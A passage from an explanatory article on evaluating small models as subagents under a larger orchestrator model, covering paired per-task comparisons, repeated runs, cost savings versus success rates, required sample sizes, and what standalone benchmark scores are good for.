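Pairing the results by task can also show that a difference is unlikely to be chance when the totals alone cannot. Without the instruction, Sol solved 29 tasks with its own subagents and 22 with MiniCPM. That difference of 14 percentage points is within the margin of error for an unpaired comparison. If switching to MiniCPM lost eight tasks and gained one, a difference that large would arise by chance only about 4% of the time. If it lost eleven and gained four, the same difference would arise by chance about 12% of the time. Both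 cases give the same totals, so researchers should also publish the result for each task.

Partial credit and repeated runs also make it easier to tell models apart. Benchek and colleagues scored models on 160 tasks with an average of 14 criteria each, averaged three runs and compared the models task by task. They could distinguish every pair of models at least two places apart in the ranking, including Muse Spark 1.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, which differed by 4.6 points. An unpaired comparison of single pass-or-fail results on 160 tasks would have had a margin of error of about ±11 points.

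Their results also show why a single run is unreliable. When each model tried every task eight times, the best one fully succeeded at least once on 21.5% of tasks, but no model fully succeeded all eight times on more than 2.6%. Repeating runs averages out this luck, but it doesn't make up for having too few tasks, because 50 tasks may not represent the developer's work no matter how often the system repeats them.

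A cost saving is much easier to establish than an equal success rate. In the coding tests, delegation lowered Sol's cost on each of the longest tasks, and a few dozen tasks are enough to confirm a saving that consistent. In the usual summary that a small subagent "cuts cost without losing quality," the claim about cost is therefore better supported than the claim about quality.

Before testing, a developer should decide how large a drop in success rate is acceptable, which depends on how much harm an undetected error would do. If the limit is five percentage points, and one in five tasks turns out differently under the two systems, the test needs about 310 tasks. At DeepSWE prices, running them with Sol's own subagents and then with Qwen would cost about $900. A team that saves $1.30 per task recovers that after about 700 tasks. A team that runs ten tasks a week should probably accept the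 uncertainty and monitor the results in use.

Live use can supply the larger sample. Sharma and Mehta suggest first running a new model on a copy of real requests, without letting it change anything, and then reverting automatically to the old model if the share of correctly formatted replies falls by more than 2 percentage points. If about 98% of replies are normally correct, measuring the difference to within 2 points takes around 400 calls to each model, which a busy system makes in an hour. Wrong but well-formatted reports would still get through, so someone has to keep checking a sample of the reports.

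### What standalone scores are good for

Standalone scores cost developers little, because someone else has usually already paid for the test. Running DeepSWE's 50 tasks costs about $40 with Sol and Qwen, $64 with Sol subagents under the same instruction, and $106 with Claude Code's ordinary arrangement. Preparing good tasks from a company's own work costs far more because of the staff time involved. New small models appear every few weeks, and few developers can test them all in their own systems.

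Standalone scores are also comparable across models. Artificial Analysis puts dozens of models through the same tests, while Delegent's subagents and AOrchestra's worked on different tasks under different orchestrators, so their results can't be ranked together. Standalone scores also don't depend on any one system. A result measured in the subagent role can stop being useful when the orchestrator, harness or instruction changes, but a model's ability to use a command line or read a long document carries over to other systems.

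That makes them useful for drawing up a shortlist, especially if the developer looks at the individual benchmarks instead of the total. For a subagent that searches documents, the rate of invented answers and the results on long files matter most, and the mathematics results don't matter. For one that applies small edits across many files, FrontierCode is more similar to the actual work. The score should be for the effort setting that the subagent will use. The minimum score shouldn't be too high, because, as MiniCPM shows, a model that can't finish a single task alone may still be good enough to find the right lines for one that can.
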